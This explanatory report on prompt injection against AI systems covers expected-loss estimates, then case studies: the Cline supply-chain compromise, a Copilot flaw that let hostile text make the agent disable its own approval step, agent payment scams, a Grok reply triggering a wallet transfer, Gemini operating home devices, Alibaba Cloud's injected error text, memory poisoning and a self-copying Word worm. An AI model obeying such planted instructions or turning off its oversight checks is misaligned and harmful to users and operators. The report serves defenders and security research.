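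The danger also depends on whether someone else has to approve the treatment before the patient can get it. Thalidomide makes the most alarming scenario in the medical study, but a doctor has to prescribe it and a pharmacist has to dispense it, and either should object if the patient is pregnant. Red ginseng is sold without a prescription, and the models recommended it every time in a scenario where the patient had blood in the stool, which can be a sign of cancer. A real patient who took that advice might put off seeing a doctor for months, so the ginseng recommendation may well be more dangerous in practice.

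Some software acts on the model's output without human review. If a hiring system automatically rejects everyone outside the top ten, an honest applicant can lose an interview because of one hidden instruction that works, and will never find out why. A planted score may change nothing when a recruiter reads every application and uses the model's score only as a second opinion.

The number of readers matters as well. In a rough formula, for an instruction that the model has obeyed:

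**Expected loss = number of readers × share who act without checking × loss for each**

Suppose a hidden instruction makes a lawyer's summary of a contract leave out a penalty clause. If there is a 10% chance that she doesn't read the clause herself, and missing it would cost her client $100,000, the expected loss is $10,000. Suppose instead that hidden text on a shop's website makes a shopping assistant recommend an overpriced humidifier to 50,000 people. If 4% of them buy it and each pays $20 too much, they lose $40,000 in total. The second loss is four times as large, but nobody is likely to report it, because each of the 2,000 buyers has lost only $20 and has a working humidifier. An altered answer can also mislead people after the conversation ends, for instance when an assistant saves a false financial figure in a Word document that colleagues later use.

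### Don't models make mistakes anyway?

Models give wrong answers even when no one attacks them, and OWASP lists misinformation as a risk separate from prompt injection. A sceptic could reasonably say that planted errors add little to a problem users already have.

A model's ordinary mistakes may do more total harm than attacks. As a very rough estimate, if the rates from the medical study held for a chatbot that had a million similar conversations, and attackers reached 100 of them, the attacks would produce about 94 pieces of bad advice, compared with about 37,000 from ordinary mistakes. An operator with a limited budget might therefore help more patients by making the model better at medicine.

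Ordinary model errors aren't aimed at anyone. When a model scores 200 job applications badly, it puts some people too high and others too low, and no applicant can count on benefiting. A hidden instruction, however, favours the person who wrote it, in the decision that person cares about. A low overall error rate is therefore little comfort to somebody with a determined opponent, such as the other party in a lawsuit.

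Some of the usual ways to catch mistakes also work less well against planted errors. Running a question several times and comparing the answers can expose a random error, but if the same hidden text is in the document each time, the answers may all agree and be wrong. Looking up each citation catches invented cases, but not a summary that is accurate but omits the most important point.

Spader drew the same distinction. Connecticut had recently adopted a rule, aimed at invented cases, that people who use AI to prepare court filings must verify its output. He pointed out that the rule doesn't cover someone who corrupts the input to another person's tool. The reader can still catch the corrupted output by checking the original, and Alston & Bird recommends comparing AI output with the source file whenever a document comes from outside. For a long document, this check uses up much of the time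 the summary was supposed to save.

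## What have tool-using systems been made to do?

An agent can act on hostile text directly, by running a program, making a payment or switching on a device, whereas a misleading summary does harm only if somebody acts on it. In documented cases, hostile text has led agents to move cryptocurrency worth well over $100,000 and to roll up the shutters of a flat. A message to an agent also almost certainly led to unwanted software on developers' computers.

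### From text to action

A language model only produces text, so it can't pay anyone by itself. Suppose the office manager from the earlier examples asks her assistant to pay a supplier. The model writes a tool call that names a payment tool and gives the account number and the amount. The surrounding software checks that nothing is missing, adds the firm's banking credentials and sends the order to the bank, which receives a valid order from a customer it knows.

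The checks along this path cover form and permission, such as whether the account number has the right number of digits and whether the firm's login allows a payment of this size. The software usually can't detect whether the number came from the supplier's invoice or from a stranger's email, because the tool call looks the same either way. An agent can therefore become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority on someone else's behalf.

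One request can set off several tool calls. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini assistant plans a series of tasks and hands them to specialised agents for mail, calendars, files and home devices, each with its own tools. A user who asks for a meeting with a colleague may see only the finished invitation, not the searches that came before it.

The damage depends heavily on how much a tool can do. A tool that controls a boiler can turn it on or off, while a command-line tool runs whatever command the model writes, so it can do almost anything its user account is allowed to do, including reading files and installing programs. Coding agents need a command-line tool to build and test software, which makes them particularly valuable to hijack.

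In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days (research demonstrations; undetermined). According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, all the attacks exploited assistants that could both access someone's accounts and act on them. In one case, a click gave a browser assistant a valid command to start a task, and the assistant didn't check that its user had made the click.

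### Cline: from a public message to developers' machines

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with about five million installs. Anyone with a GitHub account can report a problem to its developers by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025, the developers set up an automated job in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could trigger the job and that Claude could run commands on the machine that ran it.

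The job ran on a temporary machine and could read Cline's code but not change it. However, it shared stored files with a second job, which published a test version of Cline every night and held the tokens (passwords for programs) needed to do so. Anyone who gained control of the first job could tamper with the files that the second one used, and so get the tokens. Anyone with those tokens could also publish the versions that ordinary users install.

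In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes finding the weakness in late December. He tested it on a copy of the project, where Claude followed his hostile text every time. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest rate of successful attacks in the Gray Swan competition described earlier, at 0.5%. The gap is large, though the two results aren't directly comparable, because Khan doesn't give the number of tests and the competition counted only attacks that the user wouldn't notice. One likely reason for the gap is that Khan's text looked like a routine step in a programming job. An operator who had picked this model for its competition score would have had very little protection against this attack.

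The table combines the accounts by Cline and Khan with Bargury's (2026) investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. Developers download Cline's command-line program from npm, a public registry.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the weakness to Cline privately. Three more attempts to reach the company, the last on 7 February, get him nothing but a ticket number. |
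| 28 January | An unknown GitHub user opens a hostile issue in Cline's public project and closes it about five minutes later. |
| 31 January to 3 February | The nightly publishing job fails in an unusual way, which Khan later interprets as a sign of tampering. |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings. Cline removes the automated job within 30 minutes and begins to replace its tokens, but deletes the wrong npm token. |
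| 10 February | Somebody writes to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold tokens that still work. Khan tells Cline. |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old tokens. |
| 17 February | Somebody uses the surviving npm token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. The company replaces it about eight hours later. |

Bargury recovered the deleted hostile issue from a public archive and found that it was 12 days older than Khan's post about the flaw, so the attacker didn't learn the method from that post. Bargury believes the attacker copied tests that Khan had run in a publicly visible copy of the project, and Khan confirmed that the copy had been public. Cline had had Khan's private report for 27 days when the hostile issue appeared. Some accounts wrongly place the attack after Khan's post. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026),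 for example, dates it to eight days afterwards, which is when the unauthorised version appeared.

Nobody has published a log showing the token's theft. Before the unauthorised release, Khan called the issue-reading job only the most obvious route, and Cline's explanation describes what an attacker could have done with that job. But the recovered issue, the strange failures a few days later and the anonymous email are all consistent with the same explanation, and no one has proposed another. The hostile text very likely led to the theft (confirmed harm; undetermined). Cline's account doesn't mention an input detector.

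### What the unauthorised version did

The unauthorised version differed from the previous release only in its version number and one added instruction, which installed a second program on developers' computers without their asking for it. That program, OpenClaw, is a legitimate open-source agent that can run commands and open files on its user's computer.

Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. This is about what one would expect, since Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, gives 418,545 downloads of Cline's program over 30 days, or roughly 4,650 in eight hours. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared.

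The number of people affected is harder to estimate, because companies' build servers download packages automatically and one developer may download the same version on several machines. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so some computers did install it. But nobody has published a count of affected developers.

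Likhith and Plate disagree about how dangerous this was. Likhith warns that OpenClaw runs permanently in the background and can reach passwords and files, which would give an attacker lasting access. Plate, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that the unauthorised version neither installed nor started the background service. He saw no need for users to change their passwords and thought the attack had "more the character of a prank". Plate's assessment seems the better guide to the actual damage, because Likhith's warning is mostly about what OpenClaw can do once it is running. Cline also says nobody accessed any user data.

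The GitHub Advisory Database's official notice, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates the severity as low. Bargury thinks it should get the highest rating because a stranger had gained the power to publish software under Cline's name. The low rating reflects what the stranger did with that power. The same 4,000 downloads could have installed a program that stole passwords, and nothing in Cline's systems would have prevented it.

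Bargury suspects that the attacker was hunting for bugs rather than planning a crime. The day before posting the hostile issue, the same account had been testing a project that the software company New Relic set up for people looking for security flaws. The attacker also chose a harmless program to install, which fits this theory. But most bug hunters stop well before installing software on strangers' computers.

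The attack could have been far worse, because the nightly job also held the tokens for publishing Cline's most widely used product, a code editor extension that often updates automatically. Cline successfully replaced the tokens on 9 February and found no other unauthorised version when it checked every release since December. If the attacker already had the tokens in early February, as the anonymous email partly suggests, they could have sent a harmful update to a large share of Cline's users.

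An input detector that recognised the hostile issue would have stopped this at the start. Once the attacker had the token, even a perfect detector couldn't help, because publishing the false version didn't involve a model. Snyk says a scanner for hostile prompts wouldn't catch the tampering with stored files either. At that stage the outcome depended on ordinary security work. Cline ignored the report and deleted the wrong token, and has admitted both mistakes. It has since removed the AI job and says any future automation of this kind will only read and won't be able to run commands.

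Other projects may have had the same weakness. Cline had built its job with a ready-made Anthropic component that lets Claude work on GitHub projects. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports that this component could expose credentials when an agent read untrusted text from GitHub (research demonstration; undetermined).

### An agent that could switch off its own approval step

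At Cline, nobody had to approve the commands that Claude ran. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from the Microsoft 365 Copilot of the EchoLeak case, was supposed to get the developer's approval before running a command in agent mode. But it could change a project's files without asking, including a settings file that controlled the approval step.

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on a security research blog, shows that hostile text in a source file could make Copilot turn off the approval step and then run commands with the developer's permissions. The researcher demonstrated this by having Copilot open the calculator on his computer, a traditional, harmless way to show that an attacker could have run anything. He then connected the machine to a server that could control it remotely (research demonstration; undetermined). He doesn't say whether a detector checked the hostile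 text.

He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025 to Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Microsoft fixed it in August. Microsoft was already working on the problem. At least two other researchers had independently found the same flaw at around the same time, so a criminal could plausibly have found it too.

There is no sign that attackers have exploited CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio. The public record, CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), rates its severity 7.8 out of 10, which counts as high. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, entered "none" for exploitation and "total" for technical impact. But it made that entry the day after the flaw became public, so the record is little help in judging whether developers who were slow to install the fix were attacked later.

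The Copilot flaw has a high severity rating but no known victims. The Cline incident did more harm, with thousands of downloads, despite its low rating. Both ratings are defensible, because the Copilot score describes what an attacker could do with the flaw, while the Cline rating describes what one attacker did.

A better model would have been only a partial defense. The Stack reports that Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, tested several models against attacks on Copilot and found that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted best, but he could still trick it reliably. He concluded that users needed to watch carefully what the model was doing. That advice helps only if users can still refuse an action, and this flaw let the agent take away that chance.

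### Has anyone lost money?

In the summer of 2026 the security company Zscaler found web pages designed to make agents spend money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes one that posed as the manual for a programming tool. Text hidden from human visitors presented a $3 licence key as the solution to an error message. An agent looking for help with a coding problem might find the page through a search and treat the purchase as part of its task (attempt in the wild; undetermined). The scam also targeted human developers, with the same offer shown openly on the page. Zscaler traced ten such sites to a single GitHub account.

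There is no evidence that any agent outside a laboratory paid the scammer. Zscaler looked up the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet, whose transactions are public, and found only payments larger than the page requested, possibly from earlier scams. The page also accepted cards, so a few $3 purchases could have been made without appearing in the wallet. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses, but Zscaler's report doesn't support that.

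To test how agents would react, Zscaler also built one with a web browser and a payment tool, set no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models with no real money at stake. Four of them paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", which doesn't fit a test with pretend money. But the test does show that real pages, already online, could get some models to pay if they were given a payment tool.

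Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suggests in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that scammers ask for only $1 to $5 to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. With payments this small, a scam needs many victims. If 10,000 agents with payment tools read the page and 15% of them paid, about the share of models that paid in the test, the scammer would collect $4,500. The real share could be very different, because people use some models far more than others.

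A second set of pages targeted the user's money less directly. They imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency, and included hidden text telling AI systems to treat the imitation as the official site. An agent that accepted the fake might send its user there to log in. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that none of the 26 models accepted the fake when they also had the genuine site for comparison. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another (attempt in the wild; undetermined).

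An earlier attack, in May 2026, did move money. An attacker on the social network X got xAI's chatbot Grok to post a public reply that Bankrbot, an automated trading agent, treated as a payment order. Bankrbot could make payments from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, and it transferred 3 billion tokens to the attacker. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000 (confirmed harm; undetermined).

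The final loss may have been much smaller. ThreatCluster (2026), a news aggregator, reports that 80% of the money came back after somebody identified and contacted the attacker. Based on its estimate of $175,000, the remaining loss would be $35,000. But an aggregator's summary is weak evidence, and the tokens' price can change quickly.

The attacker never obtained the wallet's private key, the secret code that normally authorises payments, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. Grok didn't have to make a payment itself. It only wrote a reply, which was dangerous because Bankrbot was watching public posts for commands. A chatbot with no payment tool can therefore still cause a payment if other software acts on what it writes. A detector in front of Bankrbot might not have helped, because Bankrbot received a plain payment order from an account linked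 to the wallet.

### Lights, shutters and a boiler

Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes how Nassi and colleagues used a calendar invitation to make Gemini operate devices in a flat in Tel Aviv. The demonstration, which became public in August 2025, was meant to show that hostile text could have physical effects. The invitation contained hidden instructions, which Gemini read when the user asked about upcoming events. Gemini then turned off the lights, raised the shutters on four windows at the same time and turned on the boiler (research demonstration; undetermined).

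Gemini was using access the resident had given it. She had connected her lights and boiler so that she could control them by talking to the assistant. A user with no connected devices would have been safe from this result, but not from all the others. The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks on their own accounts, using invitations, emails and shared documents. Some deleted calendar appointments or sent spam. Others made Gemini open other apps on the phone to locate the user or start a live video stream of them.

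Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. Their scale, adapted from a standard for cars, combines the possible damage with the likelihood of an attack. Switching on a boiler counts as moderate damage to the user's safety, while opening a window counts as severe because a burglar could climb in. The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is, based on factors such as the equipment, skill and time it takes, rather than how often anyone tries it. The ratings are therefore compatible with Google's response, reported in Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*, that such attacks are "exceedingly rare", because attacks that were easy in early 2025 could still be rare.

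It is unclear whether the invitation got past an input detector. Google's planned safeguards included classifiers for hostile prompts, but according to the paper, these and the other safeguards either didn't work or weren't yet in use during the study. The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025 to Google, which asked for 90 days to respond. Before the findings became public, Google added classifiers, stricter handling of links and more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions. The researchers estimated that safeguards could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. In its statement for the paper, Google described the techniques as "theoretical", although they had already been used to open a set of shutters.

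### When the instructions come from a trusted provider

The hostile text in all these cases came from a stranger, but in early December 2026 a developer in China received unwanted instructions from a company whose services he was using. His AI agent was working through the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing power and storage. After about an hour of normal use, many of his requests began to fail. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that some of the error messages contained a long block of English text addressed to the agent (attempt in the wild; undetermined).

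The text contained requests for information about the computer and its user, including his login name, the email address attached to his code and the online location of his project. It also contained requests for the name of the agent's model and for its current task, instructions and available tools. None of this was relevant to what the developer had asked the agent to do. Like a leaked system prompt, the answers could help a later attacker.

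There is no evidence that any agent handed over the information. The developer supplied none of it, and Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any from others. The developer doesn't appear to have had a detector, and it isn't clear whether his agent refused the request or he noticed it first.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed that the text was its own. In a statement on 2 December, it described the text as a defence against automated abuse. According to the company, a user's agent had sent requests so fast that a security rule blocked them and asked for details of the agent's runtime environment. The company said it would have used the answers only for security. It promised to use such countermeasures only where it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts.

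The explanation doesn't fit all of the developer's findings. He got the same text in reply to a single request, as long as the request was identified as coming from the official tool. When he changed the identification slightly, he got an ordinary error message. This looks more like a rule aimed at the tool than one triggered by heavy traffic. His earlier hour of use may have flagged his account, which would explain why another forum user couldn't reproduce the result. Most of the technical evidence comes from this one person's computer. It is unclear whether the company has stopped the practice completely.

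Alibaba Cloud's stated motive resembles that of ICML, the conference that hid instructions in research papers to catch reviewers who broke its rules on AI. Both organisations had a real problem with automated use and responded by giving instructions to somebody else's model. But ICML only wanted a recognisable sign in the review, whereas Alibaba Cloud asked for private information. Even if the company described its motives truthfully, its text was a hostile prompt, because the agent's user hadn't asked for this and probably wouldn't have wanted it.

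The developer checked whether an intruder might have altered the messages in transit. They came over a secure connection with a valid certificate, which is strong evidence that Alibaba Cloud's own servers had sent them. But a valid certificate doesn't mean the agent should do what the sender asks. To save time, an operator might reasonably run the input detector only on web pages and strangers' emails, and let results from an official tool go straight to the model. The detector would then never have checked these messages.

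## Can the damage last or spread?

Operators tend to trust text from inside their own systems even more than results from an official tool. Hostile text can get into an assistant's saved notes or a colleague's report, though both look safe. A single prompt that the filter misses can then do damage long after the conversation ends.

The hostile text can persist after the conversation ends. The application may store it, for example in a shared document, and give it to the model again later. The model's output may also carry it to other people, whose assistants then read it.

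### Why the detector gets only one chance

Many assistants have a memory, a store of facts and instructions that the application adds to later conversations. Suppose the office manager from the earlier examples asks her assistant on Monday to summarise a supplier's web page. The page contains a hostile prompt that the detector misses, and the assistant saves a false note about her preferences. On Thursday she asks for help choosing an insurer. The detector checks her harmless question, then the application adds the note from memory, and the model treats it as something she wants. A detector that checks only new text from outside could have caught the attack only on Monday, because by Thursday the false note was already in memory.

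Shared folders and search indexes (the catalogues that assistants use to find documents) can also hold hostile text. The EchoLeak email sat in a mailbox until an ordinary question led Copilot to retrieve it.

The next detector is even less likely to flag hostile text that spreads through output. If the office manager sends a colleague a report containing that text, the colleague's assistant receives a file from a real person at the same company. A detector set up to screen strangers' files would skip it.

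In a June post on protecting AI memory, Microsoft (2026) points out that an attacker has to succeed within a single prompt if the assistant has no memory. If it does, the attacker can plant something now and benefit later, when the user is less alert. Microsoft concludes that defences that look at only one turn at a time aren't enough. Assistants also often update their memory in the background, so there may be no obvious moment to ask the user for approval. These attacks are harder to investigate too, because the strange answer may appear weeks after the assistant read the web page that caused it.

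Microsoft 365 Copilot has classifiers that inspect content before it enters memory, and it also checks whether saving the content fits what the user asked for. Microsoft also recommends checking stored memories again before the model uses them. These checks give the operator more chances to catch hostile text, though a classifier that missed it on arrival may well miss it again. A better detector installed later will protect only against new text unless the operator also scans what is already stored.

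The earlier formula for expected harm counted at most one harmful event for each miss. Suppose the office manager asks 20 questions every working day and the false note affects one answer in 50. If she finds the note after six months, or about 125 working days, she will have asked about 2,500 questions and received about 50 altered answers, all from one miss.

### CoSnitch: a memory that survives a new password

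CoSnitch, one of the sets of Copilot flaws counted earlier, had a lasting effect of this kind. The security company Varonis found the flaws in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's free assistant for consumers. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies, didn't have them.

*The AI That Ratted Itself Out*, a United Nations University explainer, describes how one click on a link could make Copilot read the victim's connected Gmail, Google Drive and calendar and send the contents to an outsider. In Varonis' demonstration, Copilot extracted whole emails, including some containing passwords (research demonstration; undetermined).

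When a user asked Copilot to summarise a hostile web page, it could save the attacker's instructions in the user's memory. The instructions remained there even after the user changed their password, signed out or switched devices. Most people would take these steps if they thought somebody had got into their account, and they work well against a thief with a stolen password, but they don't help here because the instructions are saved to the account itself.

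According to UNU, such instructions could steer later answers, hold back information or make a genuine security warning look harmless. The last is particularly worrying because it could stop the victim from noticing a second attack. No victim is known, and UNU reports that Varonis had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws before the fix.

Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. The vulnerability, CVE-2026-24301, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, which is "high" on the standard scale, where "critical" starts at 9.0. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026), an alert from that country's computer emergency team, also lists it as high, but UNU calls it critical.

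Closing the route a hostile prompt used doesn't by itself remove anything that came in through it. UNU and Sri Lanka CERT advise users to regularly check their assistant's saved memories and delete anything suspicious. UNU adds that most people never do this.

### Companies that plant recommendations

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that ordinary businesses were also trying to plant advertising in the memories of people's AI assistants. Many websites now have a button that offers to summarise the page with the visitor's own assistant. Microsoft found that some of these buttons contained prompts intended to make the assistant treat the company as a trusted source, or recommend it first, in later conversations (attempts in the wild; undetermined).

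Over 60 days, the researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links in email traffic. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the trend to free, ready-made tools whose makers promote them as a way to get AI to cite a website more often.

There is much less evidence about what the prompts achieved. Microsoft demonstrated the effect with a fictional website, which afterwards appeared as a trusted source in the assistant's list of saved memories. The post's most alarming case is an invented one, in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider on his assistant's advice. The figure of 50 is the number of prompts found, so it doesn't show how many people clicked or how many assistants saved anything. The real number of prompts is probably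 higher, because the count covers only links that turned up in email and the buttons are mostly on websites. Results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the reported behaviour no longer occurred.

These prompts are hard for a detector to classify. The visitor clicks the button herself, so the prompt arrives as if she had typed it, as in the SearchLeak case. Plenty of users also have honest reasons to tell their assistant which newspaper or medical site they prefer, so the wording doesn't show whether she meant to make the request.

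A slightly biased recommendation for invoicing software does little harm, but a planted preference for one health website is more serious because it could affect the answer to every medical question the user asks for months. Microsoft also points out that many of these sites have comment sections. An assistant that trusts the site may give extra weight to whatever strangers post there, so a company that only wanted more visitors could unintentionally help a criminal.

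### The Word documents that passed it on

The clearest demonstration of spread in a widely used product came from Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, on 28 July 2026. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) reports that hostile text in a Word document could make Copilot alter another document it was drafting or editing. Copilot could also copy the hostile text into that second document, which then had the same effect on the next one, even if the original was no longer present (research demonstration; undetermined).

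Måløy illustrates this with an employee who is writing a financial report. She downloads a market analysis from a reputable website, unaware that somebody has broken into the site and tampered with the file. When she gives the analysis to Copilot as source material, Copilot changes her company's own figures in the report. She shares the report, a colleague uses it as a source for his, and Copilot changes the figures in his report too. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, writes that the attack could halve the numbers.

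The false figures can also outlast the hostile text. If the colleague has typed a halved revenue figure into a spreadsheet, a scan that removes the hostile text from every document won't correct the spreadsheet. The error then spreads from one person to another with no AI involved.

Måløy reported the problem privately to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, with videos and the exact prompts. He had planned to publish after 90 days, but two extensions brought the coordination period to 144 days. During that time Microsoft tried two mitigations:

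- On 3 April it introduced a new way of editing documents with Copilot. This stopped Måløy's original prompt. On 9 April, the day he confirmed that it had, he got the same behaviour with a different prompt, which altered financial figures.
- On 14 July it moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. A day later he reproduced the attack, including the spread, on the even newer GPT-5.6.

The first result is what one would expect if the change blocked a particular wording without fixing the underlying weakness. The second fits GPT-5.6 Sol's weak results in the tests described earlier. As with ReLeak, though, a persistent researcher's success doesn't show how often the attack works.

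He published while the attack still worked, but described only the general problem and withheld the prompts. He argues that organisations can't protect themselves against a risk they haven't heard of, and that this one affects routine office work. Staying silent longer would not have made them any safer, and it would have kept them from making an informed decision.

Attackers also read security blogs, so they could learn from Måløy's announcement that such an attack was possible, which is useful to know even without the prompts. But defenders gained more from the announcement than they would have from the prompts. Måløy advises them to treat outside documents as untrusted and to review documents before and after Copilot works on them, and they can do this without knowing the exact wording. He concedes that no step available to customers solves the problem completely.

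Constantin reported on 30 July that the attack still worked, and no public report of a fix is known as of early December 2026. Microsoft could have changed Copilot on its own servers without announcing it, and a newer model may have made the attack less reliable. Without a published retest, a company that uses Copilot for Word would be wise to assume the problem remains.

### What would turn this into an outbreak?

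Måløy calls his attack a worm, meaning something that copies itself from one system to the next. He credits Morris II, a 2024 experiment in which researchers got a hostile prompt to copy itself between AI email assistants in a laboratory (research demonstration; undetermined). Morris II is named after the Morris worm, which disrupted thousands of computers on the early internet in 1988. Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, writes that Måløy's was the first hidden text he had seen that was designed to copy itself. Måløy claims, more cautiously, that it is among the first public demonstrations to work through normal use of mainstream office software.

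Text that can copy itself doesn't necessarily cause an outbreak. As with a disease, each case has to produce more than one new case on average. If a carrier is a document that contains the hostile text, then:

**New carriers from each carrier = number of times people reuse it with an assistant × chance that the assistant copies the text**

Suppose people use each carrier as source material for four later documents, and the assistant copies the text 20% of the time. Each carrier then produces 0.8 new ones on average, and the spread dies out after about four new carriers in total. If the assistant copies the text 30% of the time, each carrier produces 1.2 new ones, which adds up to about 31 new carriers after ten rounds, and the number keeps growing. These figures are invented, but they show that a fairly small change in how often the assistant copies the text can determine whether the spread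 dies out or keeps growing.

Reuse varies widely between documents. Most reports are probably never reused, while a template or a monthly sales report may feed into dozens of later files. Even with an average of four, a few documents could therefore account for nearly all the spread.

How fast the attack spreads depends on whether a person has to take part. In the Word case, somebody chooses the source document and starts Copilot each time, so one round might take days, which would give someone time to notice the wrong figures. An assistant that read and answered incoming mail without supervision could complete a round in seconds.

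For the prompt to spread, the next recipient must also have an assistant that it works on. A prompt written for Copilot may do nothing in another product, although some attack strategies in the Gray Swan competition worked on several families of models. A prompt that works only on Copilot could still spread widely, since Constantin puts the number of paid Copilot seats at 30 million.

An input detector could help to keep the number of new carriers below one, but its average catch rate is a poor guide to whether it will. Copies of one prompt are nearly identical, so a detector that catches 80% of hostile prompts in tests will probably catch either almost all of the copies or almost none. The similarity can also help defenders, because once a vendor has identified the text, a single update could block most of the copies, at least until an attacker writes a new version.

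Måløy, Constantin and Willison report no outbreak among real users, though none of them describes looking for one. The Cline compromise put unwanted software on other people's computers through an ordinary-looking update, but the hostile text that probably started the compromise stayed where the attacker had posted it.

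## How much harm has been recorded, and how much could go unseen?

Few people seem to have looked for hostile text spreading among real users, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it isn't happening. Public records of prompt injection as a whole have a similar problem. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, published on 3 August 2026, ranks prompt injection as the most serious security risk for applications built on language models, as earlier editions did. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it wouldn't have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks only by the number of recorded incidents.

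### How OWASP made its ranking

Earlier editions relied on the judgment of security practitioners. For 2026 the project also collected 7,714 incident records and used classifiers to sort the 6,639 (86%) that had enough detail. The security company ReversingLabs reports that votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and incident data for one-quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want one unusual year of data to outweigh the views of hundreds of experienced people.

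These weights make it hard for other risks to outrank the one practitioners fear most. Suppose each risk gets one score out of ten for votes and another for incidents. A risk with 10 for votes and 0 for incidents totals 7.5, while one with 6 for votes and 10 for incidents totals only 7. These scores are invented, but they show how prompt injection could come first with very few incidents. By contrast, Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the incident data.

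The totals also don't measure how many people were harmed, because "incident" is used loosely here. Many of the records come from public vulnerability databases, which list software flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak, for example, has such a record but no known victim. Other records come from a database of harms involving AI. That database may include a car dealer whose chatbot promises a one-dollar car, but such a case is unlikely to get a vulnerability record because the problem lies in one company's setup rather than in a product that others use.

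OWASP explains the low count by saying that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." Defences probably stop many attacks. But Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them, which doesn't fit that explanation well. Hard work on security also tends to add records to a vulnerability database, because people who search for flaws report them, as they have with Microsoft's Copilot.

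Three other explanations are possible, and more than one could be true. People may classify incidents by their results rather than their cause, criminals may have easier ways to make money, and successful attacks may go unnoticed.

### Incidents filed under something else

When a hostile prompt makes an agent run a harmful command, the person who records the flaw can call it prompt injection or command injection. If the agent leaks data, "sensitive information disclosure", the second category in OWASP's ranking, fits just as well.

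For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub security advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mentioned language models or related software. Because the advisories had no field for whether a model was involved, two of the researchers read 100 of them and assigned OWASP's categories by hand, using more than one where necessary. They found prompt injection in 18, making it the third most common category. The advisories themselves usually used older labels for these flaws, such as command injection.

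At least 13 of the 18 advisories also belonged under "excessive agency" (giving a model too much power) or "improper output handling" (using its output without checks). If a classifier had to choose one category for each advisory, as few as five might have stayed under prompt injection. OWASP's classifiers may have worked differently, but this shows how easily prompt injection can fall in a ranking even when the attacks haven't changed.

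The standard catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, but people seem to use it rarely and sometimes wrongly. In November 2026, vuln.today's *CWE-1427* listed only 17 flaws under it. If the 18% from the hand-labelled sample held for all 260 advisories from which Shifat and colleagues drew it, that group alone would contain about 47. The comparison is rough because the two sources cover different periods and software, and the list of 17 may be incomplete. One of the 17 concerns a building-control tool that can be made to load the wrong file, and its description doesn't mention a language model. A flaw in Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, has two labels in the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, so how it is counted depends on which label is used (research demonstration; undetermined).

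This is good evidence that the count is low partly because of how records were filed. OWASP could estimate the size of that effect by having people reread a random sample of its 6,639 records.

### What scans of the web found

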